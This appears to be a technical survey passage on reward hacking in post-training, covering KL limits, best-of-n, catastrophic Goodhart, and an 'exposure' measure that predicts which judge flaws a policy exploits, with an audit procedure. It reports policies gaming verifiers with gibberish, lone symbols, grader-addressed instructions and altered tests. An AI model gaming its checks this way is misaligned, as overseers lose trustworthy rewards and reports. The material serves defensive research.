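Under a penalty, a flaw also has to be worth its price. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work through a simple model with one good output and a group of bad ones that the reference policy produces with total probability $\epsilon$. The judge scores the bad outputs higher by a margin $\gamma$. In the notation used here, they take over more than half of the tilted policy's output when

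$$\beta < \frac{\gamma}{\ln\big((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon\big)}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a margin of 0.1 points, the threshold is about 0.0145. At the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a flaw with a reference probability of one in a million would need a margin of only 0.014 points.

A judge with such a flaw can look very accurate in testing. In the same model, where the bad outputs have a gold score of $-1$ and the good one has a gold score of 0, the values above give the judge a mean squared error of only 0.0012 on the reference policy's own outputs. Correcting the judge by labeling more of those outputs can take many labels. If there are 100 distinct bad outputs and each label corrects the judge only on the output it covers, Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem implies that 71,000 labels would, with 95% probability, still leave enough flaws for strong optimization to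 exploit. If the labeled outputs come instead from a distribution shifted towards outputs that training could make common, fewer than 1,600 labels correct all 100 with the same probability. Real judges generalize from one label to similar outputs, so the gap should be smaller in practice.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n needs no training. The system samples $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

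$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

a bound that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists along with versions for other divergences. For $n = 1000$, it comes to 5.9 nats. If a flaw has a probability of 0.001 and the judge gives it the top score, at least one of the 1,000 samples contains it in 63% of cases, since $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. Best-of-n then returns it.

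Many papers treat the bound as the exact KL divergence. The bound is accurate when there are many possible responses and ties are rare, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact value in two examples and finds that the exact divergence can level off while the bound keeps rising. The same happens in the example with three responses. With $n = 1000$, the exact divergence is 4.2 nats, and it can never exceed 6.9 nats, the divergence of a policy that always gives the bogus response. At $n = 60{,}000$, the bound is 10 nats.

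Two policies at the same KL divergence can produce a rare flaw at very different rates. Best-of-19, which has a KL bound of about 2 nats, returns a flaw that originally had probability 0.001 in 1.9% of cases. The most harmful policy at 2 nats produces it 39% of the time. Best-of-n can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as before, while a trained policy can make a rare response hundreds of times as likely and stay within the same limit by keeping the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. A judge that passes a best-of-n test at a given KL divergence may therefore still fail against a trained policy at the same divergence.

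### How far an average can move

The price of a flaw applies to a chosen set of responses. A separate result limits how far a KL budget can move an average score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof. It assumes that the score has light tails under the reference policy, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $\mu$ for the mean under the reference policy. The assumption is that for every $t > 0$,

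$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

A standard inequality, which also follows from the optimality of the tilted policy, says that for any function $f$ and any policy with KL divergence $K$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \le K + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^f]$. Setting $f = t(r-\mu)$ and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

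The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Doubling the possible gain therefore takes four times as many nats.

The proof works for any light-tailed quantity, including the judge's error $e$ from the decomposition $r = g + e$. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a policy at 2 nats can raise its average error by at most 1 point, and a policy at 8 nats by at most 2 points. For a score confined to a fixed range, $\sigma$ can always be set to half the range, though the resulting bound can be too loose to be useful. With a yes/no judge, $\sigma = 0.5$, so the bound at 2 nats limits the rise in average reward to 1, which no policy could exceed anyway because the reward is either 0 or 1. For that kind of judge, the KL divergence needed to exploit a flaw is more informative.

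The bound fails when the error has heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then raise the average error by any amount at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose that for every $x$ above 1, the judge overrates a response from the reference policy by more than $x$ points with probability $1/x^2$. Errors above 10,000 points then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises its average error by about 20 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. More extreme errors allow the same increase at a smaller KL divergence. If the policy instead produces errors above a million points once in 100,000 responses, the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats.

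In that case, the judge's average score can become very large while the gold score stays at the level of the reference policy, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for the tilted policy also breaks down, since $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$ and there is no best policy. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's gold score grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. They think quality and error are probably not independent in practice.

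A language model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many responses, so the scores of those responses cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify and included one outlier. They concluded that the rewards were probably light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors were light-tailed too.

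They also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scores highly, a method close to the attacks in the older robustness literature. The best sequence it found had a log-probability of about $-1{,}340$ under the Llama model. Using it in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02 points. A policy could gain far more with the same KL by choosing its better ordinary responses. This is probably the clearest example of an attack that succeeds on a single input but is almost worthless to a policy under a KL limit. We learn little from it about the flaws that matter to such a policy, which are those in how Starling scores text the policy might plausibly write.

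### Measured curves

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. At OpenAI, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators, trained smaller judges on its preferences, and optimized policies against those judges. They then plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. With coefficients $a$ and $b$ that differ from judge to judge, the curves that fitted were

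$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

Both curves rise and then fall, with the best-of-n curve peaking at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger judges had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 6 nats, and it held when they tested it at 10 nats, with $n = 60{,}000$. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards would be.

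If quality and error were independent and both normally distributed, each extra point of judge score would raise quality by a fixed amount on average, equal to the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. The gold score would therefore never fall. The measured curves do fall, so the error must depend on which responses the policy produces. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those the judge was trained on.

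"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same judge score. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the judge's score instead of KL. The paper therefore warns against using KL to compare optimization across methods. Training can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, and all of these changes count towards the KL.

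*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The paper uses win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula's typical fitting error is half that of a quadratic in KL.

More recently, Aouad and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. They trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and applied best-of-n, up to about 8 nats. With $M$ comparisons, the highest gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Their theory explains this growth, since it puts the possible gain at about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K, \ln M)}$, ignoring how relevant the comparisons are to a given prompt. Going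 beyond about $\ln M$ nats therefore brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the judge's errors, and ten times as much data raises this limit by only 2.3 nats.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they don't distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$ nearly as well. For the smallest judge with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explains 99.2% of the variation and $\ln M$ explains 99.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Aouad and colleagues got the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation to the tilted policy, made by reweighting the 8,192 saved responses. They leave tests with actual policy training to future work. The experiment mostly misses flaws much rarer than one in 10,000, because they don't appear in the saved responses.

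### Whether training runs have a KL limit

All of these calculations start from a KL figure, and real runs often don't supply a useful one.

Most theorems assume a hard limit on KL, but developers usually set a penalty, and the KL that results from a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the judge's scores. If the example judge's scores were all doubled, a penalty of $\beta = 0.02$ would produce the tilted policy that the table lists for 0.01, and the mean gold score would fall from 0.27 to almost zero. A hard limit of 2.4 nats would still produce the same policy as before. Retraining a judge on more data can widen the gaps between its scores, so a $\beta$ that worked for one judge may be too weak for its successor. Some developers adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL near a target, which is closer to a hard limit. Kwa and colleagues think that with heavy-tailed error, such a target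 would probably leave the policy little better than the reference policy.

The figures can also have different units. The KL divergence needed to exploit a flaw is in nats per response, and a response's KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each of its tokens. GRPO averages its KL term over tokens, so its figure is in nats per token. A small figure per token can add up to a large divergence over a whole response. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 5 nats for a 500-token response and 20 nats for a 2,000-token response. With 20 nats, a policy can always give a response that the reference policy would produce once in about 500 million samples.

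Many experiments use no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied it, the gold score at a given KL divergence stayed the same, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. All 36 main runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* also omit the KL penalty.

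A larger recent study reached a similar result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO against several language model judges. They left out the KL term by default because they had not found that it improved performance, but they also tested coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on an 8-billion-parameter policy. The judge in these tests gave its score without reasoning first, and a much larger model supplied the gold score. Reward hacking was similar at every setting.

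A rough calculation suggests why the KL penalty did not prevent the hacking. Because GRPO rescales advantages within each group, the KL coefficient sets the penalty per nat in standard deviations of judge score, not in points. The advantage and the KL term are averaged over the same tokens, so response length does not change the balance between them. At a coefficient of 0.1, scoring one standard deviation higher offsets the penalty for up to 10 nats. At 0.001, it offsets the penalty for up to 1,000. Even at 0.1, the strictest setting, a policy could therefore raise its objective with a response that scores one standard deviation higher but that the reference policy gives only once in 22,000 samples. A much larger coefficient might have prevented the hacking, but it would also have held back real improvement.

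In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as common, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most practical methods include a KL term. These experiments therefore do not show that KL penalties have gone out of use. But both sources describe methods in general, and a particular run can still set the term's coefficient to zero, so a reader has to check the settings of each run.

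Without a KL penalty, the idealized optimum gives all the probability to whichever response the judge scores highest, however rare it was initially. In a real run, the number of steps, the cap on each update and the need to sample a response before reinforcing it limit how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a penalty, so doubling the steps would about quadruple the KL from the starting policy.

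The formula for the KL divergence needed to exploit a flaw still applies to such a run, because it holds for any policy, however the developers trained it. They can estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the finished policy, computing each one's log-probability under that policy and under the reference policy, and averaging the difference. If the result is 3 nats and the reference error rate is 0.1%, then at most 53% of the policy's responses are bad ones that the judge accepts. At that error rate, the formula sets no limit on the share of such responses once the divergence exceeds 6.9 nats.

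Few recent papers report the whole-response KL of their trained policies, so it is hard to know how often the formula would be useful. The older figure from Bai and colleagues, typically under 100 nats, is not encouraging. A policy at 100 nats could use any flaw with a reference probability above about one in $10^{43}$ in every response, although it would almost never sample a flaw that rare.

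## Estimating which flaws sampling will find

The KL calculations assume an optimizer with access to the judge's score for every possible response. For that optimizer, as for a gradient attacker, it is enough that a flaw exists. Training, however, can reinforce only responses the policy generates, so the number of responses in a run limits which flaws it can find.

A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step draws 76,800 responses. Suppose the starting policy triggers a flaw once in a million responses, and that this rate stays the same until the first reward. The run then has about a 7% chance of sampling the flaw. Yet a KL limit of 2 nats would allow an ideal optimizer to use it in 18% of responses. A flaw with a rate of one in 100,000 has a 54% chance of appearing at least once. A flaw with a rate of one in 10,000 should appear about eight times, but the judge may reject some of those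 responses, and a handful of rewards is rarely enough to change a policy's behavior.

### Propensity times false-positive rate

The rate at which a policy gets rewarded for one kind of bad response depends on how often it writes that kind of response and how often the judge accepts it. With $N$ responses per step, propensity $p$ and false-positive rate $f$, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

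$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f.$$

The product $pf$ is the reference error rate for that one kind of response, so it also determines the flaw's price in nats. This example compares two flaws in the same judge, with 256 responses per step:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 3% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Times written per step | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Rewarded exploits per step | 4.6 | 2.3 |

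The policy initially collects rewards for A twice as fast as for B, but someone who tests only the judge will conclude that B is the worse flaw.

### Testing the prediction

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first. They used GRPO to train the policy, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems against one of seven judges. They tracked 14 kinds of degenerate response, including lone symbols, random characters, instructions addressed to the grader, bare claims that the answer is correct, and stock opening phrases with no work after them.

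Only 19 of the unmodified policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the degenerate patterns, each at a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated the doses across three starting policies so that every pattern received every dose once. This separated a pattern's propensity from its false-positive rate, since the two might otherwise be correlated.

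The researchers measured false-positive rates by submitting each pattern to each judge as the answer to 471 problems. They measured propensities from 4,000 samples per starting policy on each of two problem sets, one hard and one easy. The original model had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts and each easy problem in five to seven. Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, the three starting policies and both problem sets. Nine more used the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns.

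Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. Twelve runs met this criterion. The first of the two evaluations marks the onset.

| Measured before training | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
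| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC, calculated here across the 24 runs with the first four judges, is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers used judge accuracy as the measure, treating less accurate judges as riskier, the AUROC was below 0.5.

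Exposure has a slightly higher AUROC than the false-positive rate. The difference is probably small because many patterns never fooled a given judge, and both measures rank those patterns last. Exposure is much better at identifying which pattern is exploited first, which is a harder test. But the 12 runs share three starting policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would.

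Lyu and colleagues then trained six more starting policies, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose the pairs so that the pattern with the higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. In four runs, that pattern had 3.6 to 5.6 times the propensity of the other but a lower false-positive rate (0.61 against 0.90, or 0.69 against 0.86). In the other two, it had about three quarters of the other's propensity but three times its false-positive rate. They recorded their predictions before training, and the policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six runs. They had required the higher exposure to be at least 1.3 times the other, so these runs don't show what happens when two patterns have nearly equal exposure.

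Exposure also gives a rough idea of timing. For the first exploits in the main runs, the onset step $t$ roughly followed

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln(\text{exposure}),$$

so doubling the exposure about halves the wait. For patterns A and B, if each were the only flaw, the formula predicts onset at about steps 58 and 119. This is what one would expect if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold. In practice, that number varied from 234 to 804. The six two-pattern runs all reached onset within the predicted 90% windows, but those windows extend by nearly a factor of two in each direction, and onset came at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step every time.

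No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs. This threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs on the three judges not used to set it. The threshold should not be applied unchanged to other training settings. For example, doubling the responses per step doubles exposure but leaves the push towards the exploit on each step about the same, because the algorithm averages its update over the batch.

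### The more accurate verifier that was exploited more often

Exposure helps to explain a puzzling result from an earlier experiment. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and a small language model re-graded the ones it rejected. They first used an off-the-shelf model for this second check, then a version they had fine-tuned for it. Among the answers the checker rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

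The fine-tuned verifier nevertheless worked less well as a reward. After about 450 iterations, the policy's reward jumped while the gold score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish. With the original verifier, reward and gold score stayed close together. But the original was also easy to fool in direct tests. It accepted 24% of empty-symbol answers and 21% of gibberish, compared with 30% and 11% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original's flaws.

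Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both verifiers, so that only the false-positive rates differed. The fine-tuned verifier accepted one symbol on 63% of problems and a stock opening phrase on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies trained from all three starting points learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier. Only one learned to exploit the original, and its starting policy was the only one that gave the original an exposure above 1.92. The fine-tuned verifier was again more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%.

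The direct tests by Huang and colleagues averaged over many strings of the same kind, which may be why the two verifiers looked so similar on symbols. Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's false-positive rate could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points, so the audit has to use the strings that the policy actually writes.

A verifier can be both accurate and hard to exploit. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a verifier that outputs a verdict without first writing any reasoning, and the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold score. In the later study, a smaller verifier from the same family accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

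### Why hard prompts make exploitation likelier

All 12 exploited runs in the main experiment used hard problems. On easy ones, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold. GRPO's group-normalized advantage, which scores each response relative to others on the same prompt, helps explain this.

Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses. The mean reward is $q$, so an accepted response is $1-q$ above the mean. The sum of squared deviations is $8q(1-q)$. Training software commonly divides this by seven to get the variance, so the advantage of an accepted response is

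$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the software divides by eight instead, the advantages are about 7% larger. In the earlier example, which divided by eight, the two accepted responses out of eight each received +1.73, whereas the formula above gives them +1.62.

An exploit that is the only accepted response in its group of eight has an advantage of 2.47. If it is one of seven accepted responses, its advantage is 0.35. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems, which gives an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, and 61% to 67% on easy ones, which gives 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

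Rejected exploits matter too, because they have negative advantages. A pattern that the judge accepts with probability $f$ has an average advantage of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8}}\;\frac{f(1-q) - (1-f)q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8}}\;\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

It is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's responses in general. Here are the two example patterns again, on prompts where the judge accepts 20% and 64% of responses:

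| Average advantage per sampled response | Pattern A ($f = 0.6$) | Pattern B ($f = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts ($q = 0.20$) | +0.94 | +1.64 |
| Easy prompts ($q = 0.64$) | −0.08 | +0.51 |

On easy prompts, training slightly discourages A despite its higher exposure, because an ordinary attempt is more likely to earn the reward. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity to get a second score. It identified the first exploited pattern as reliably as exposure did in the main and two-pattern runs, and its AUROC was 0.993. They treat this as a secondary analysis.

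The experimental results agree with the formula but cannot isolate its effect, because the hard and easy problems also came from different sources. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, exploitation occurred only on the hard set. In no pair did it occur only on the easy set. Variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation would shrink the advantages without removing the gap, since an accepted response would still receive about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues also cite CATCH, a testbed for coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, in which both the difficulty of earning reward and the model's initial propensity to hack affected when hacking emerged.

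### Patched flaws and later takeovers

In the example with three responses, correcting one of the judge's errors led the policy to exploit another. To see whether this happens in training, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the dominant pattern was the same as in the original runs. In the other two, they blocked the originally dominant pattern. A different one replaced it, and onset came only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

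Exposure correctly predicted three of the four winners, and the false-positive rate alone predicted none. In the run where exposure predicted the wrong winner, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems but also accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the pattern's average advantage was close to zero.

The same formula implies that the first exploit may not last. Suppose pattern A spreads until it fills most of each group. The judge's overall acceptance rate then approaches A's rate of 60%, and A's average advantage falls towards zero. Pattern B, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, still has an average advantage of about +0.57 and can displace A if the policy hasn't stopped producing it.

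This happened in three of the four two-pattern runs in which the winner had the lower false-positive rate. In those three runs, the other pattern reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the winner and had replaced it by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. In the fourth run, the policy had already stopped writing the other pattern, so the first exploit remained. Starting exposure therefore predicts the first exploit, but in a longer run the false-positive rates of the patterns the policy still writes probably matter more.

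### How propensities change before an exploit takes hold

Exposure uses the propensity at the start of training, but training can make a behaviour more or less common before the judge's errors reinforce it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with arithmetic problems. Their verifier graded correctly, except that it also accepted any response containing a chosen trigger word or phrase. For each trigger, they measured what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those responses tend to be correct more often than the rest.

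Rare triggers spread if their conditional advantage was positive, because training reinforced them along with correct answers. If it was negative, most died out before they could do harm. The policy exploited common triggers either way, but the damage differed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such verifier errors, gives the final accuracies for two triggers. With a correct verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%. Rewarding a polite opening word stopped progress at 64.3%, since the policy could add the word to good solutions. Rewarding a word associated with programming reduced accuracy to 0.6%, because the policy learned to write code-like text with made-up outputs.

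Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a similar relationship for judges that grade against written criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they built CHERRL, a testbed that adds a bonus to the judge's score whenever a response has a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight settings. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six settings and never began in the other two. Wang and colleagues think the features in those two settings were too rare for the policy to find in time.

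They then measured how strongly each feature was associated with good responses during the first 60 steps. On both datasets, hacking began earlier when the association was stronger. Self-praise, which was more common in poor responses, took 478 steps on one dataset and 460 on the other. The rewarded words, which were about as common in good responses as in poor ones, took 116 and 91. The comparison covers only three settings per dataset, and the onset at step 68 came so soon after the measurement that hacking may already have been building up. Still, the result agrees with the arithmetic experiments and suggests that an audit should record whether a suspicious feature is more common in correct responses.

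Wang and colleagues also separate how soon a policy discovers a flaw from how fast it then exploits it. In five of the six settings, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The exception was a strict output format, which the policy followed in only 66% of attempts even when prompted to. A pattern can therefore have enough exposure to start growing but still spread slowly because it is hard to write.

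### Differences between models and training recipes

Countdown-Code is a testbed of arithmetic puzzles in which the model can either solve the puzzle or alter the test that checks it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight off-the-shelf models on these puzzles without planting any exploits, and two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on 15,599 examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. Two models that had not learned to hack before then began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of responses. In a separate test with the number of examples fixed at 2,000, hacking generally began earlier when the examples contained more hacks.

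These results and the way the models cheated both support propensity as a cause. One model that had seen the examples almost always disabled the test, while a model that had learned to hack during reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number instead. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model saw the same examples and hardly hacked at all. Knowing which examples a model has seen is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what it writes.

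*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on propensity alone. It reports 325 training runs on coding tasks with two loopholes and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. Policies with higher initial hacking rates sometimes took longer to reach onset. The timing also varied with the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt, the learning rate and random differences between repeated runs. Reordering the same prompts could make training last almost twice as long before hacking dominated.

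This conflicts with the results on exposure less than it seems to. Lyu and colleagues mostly compared patterns within a run, where every pattern faces the same learning rate and prompts. Deng and colleagues compared the timing of runs with different settings. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Developers who can do a few small runs that end in hacking will probably predict onset more accurately with this method than with the exposure formula.

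The effect of a fixed false-positive rate can also depend on how the errors are spread over prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* found more hacking when more prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer.

### How far the exposure result generalizes

The test by Lyu and colleagues used one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, runs of 300 steps and problems whose answers are whole numbers. The planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. Planting patterns this way helps separate causes, but it doesn't imitate how such habits arise in normal development. Events became more common as the planted dose rose, from none of 112 combinations of run and pattern at 0.3% to two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%, but this trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.056$).

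Larger policies also exploit judges that have no planted patterns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a weak judge wrongly credited a response to a medical task with meeting a criterion. For policies of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. Nobody has shown that exposure would have predicted which errors those policies exploited.

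The list of patterns is the other serious limit. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during reinforcement learning to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the judge accepted wrong actions. Adding a style check stopped this. An audit that tested only a published list of tricks might well have missed this one, especially if the agent wrote only simple versions at first.

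### Auditing a judge and a policy before training

The following procedure extends the audit in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to flaws that are not on a list.

1. **Use the real starting point.** Audit the policy, prompts, sampling settings and judge exactly as the threat model lists them. Repeat the audit after any further fine-tuning, since about 1% of bad examples can change the result.
2. **Sample several thousand responses and score them with the judge.** Obtain gold scores for the accepted ones, sort the wrong ones by kind and count them. Each count, divided by the number of samples and multiplied by the responses per step, estimates that kind's exposure. With 4,000 samples and 256 responses per step, an exposure of 2 corresponds to about 31 accepted wrong responses.
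3. **Test known tricks separately.** Submit each to the judge as the answer to a few hundred prompts, in the exact form that the policy would write. If a string is too rare to appear in the samples, compute its total log-probability under the policy. When Lyu and colleagues used this in place of sampled propensity, the AUROC was 0.976. The average log-probability per token gave only 0.543, because it favours short, repetitive strings.
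4. **Repeat the calculation by difficulty.** Measure the judge's acceptance rate on easy and hard prompts, and look for patterns that it accepts more often than the policy's responses in general.
5. **Rank the patterns and write the ranking down before training.** The one with the highest exposure is the likely first exploit. Any pattern with a higher false-positive rate is a possible successor, even if its exposure is low.
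6. **Fix several flaws, then recompute.** Blocking only the leading pattern bought 10 to 20 steps in the experiments. A repaired or hardened judge needs its own audit, because its false-positive rates have changed.
7. **Run short pilots with several random seeds.** In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, the same judge and policy collapsed with five seeds out of ten.

A high count in the second step does not always predict later problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete unit tests passed some wrong programs. This inflated training reward by about 8 points, but the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. The policy apparently had no reusable way to trigger those errors. Sorting the accepted errors by kind helps distinguish scattered mistakes from a pattern that training can reinforce.

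Gold scores are still needed once training begins. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if a verifier never rejects a correct response, no monitor can tell from the training record alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong ones. Periodic regrading, as in the sample threat model, supplies this missing information and updates the propensities.

Regrading also covers flaws too rare for the first audit to find reliably. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its propensity is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence, which limits its exposure to 0.19. An audit of that size would usually miss a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 samples, but the pattern could still appear several times during the run, and more often if it tends to accompany correct answers.

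## Judging whether shared weights and the need to stay capable protect the judge

An audit will miss some flaws. Two features of policy optimization can limit the damage, but only under conditions that a judge used as the only reward often fails to meet. The first is that one set of weights answers every prompt, so a trick has to work on many prompts to be worth learning. The second is that developers want to deploy the policy, which should rule out tricks that make it useless.

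### Exploits that work on many inputs

Image attacks give an early reason to doubt that generalizing is much of a burden. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $v$ that alters a classifier's output $k$ on most images:

$$\|v\| \le \xi, \qquad P_x\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current $v$ doesn't change an image's label, it finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to $v$ and projects the result back into the allowed region. They used 10,000 images and limited the change in each pixel value to 10. The largest pixel value in an image averages about 250. The resulting perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network.

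Generalizing across images required a larger perturbation. Judging from the paper's figures, a perturbation fitted to one image needs a Euclidean length of only about 50, while the universal ones had a length of up to 2,000. That is up to 40 times as long, but still only 4% of the length of a typical image. Random changes of length 2,000 fooled the network on only 10% of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think universal perturbations do better than random ones because, for most images, the directions that cross the classifier's boundary lie close to one small subspace. A change in a random direction within that subspace fooled the network on 38% of images.

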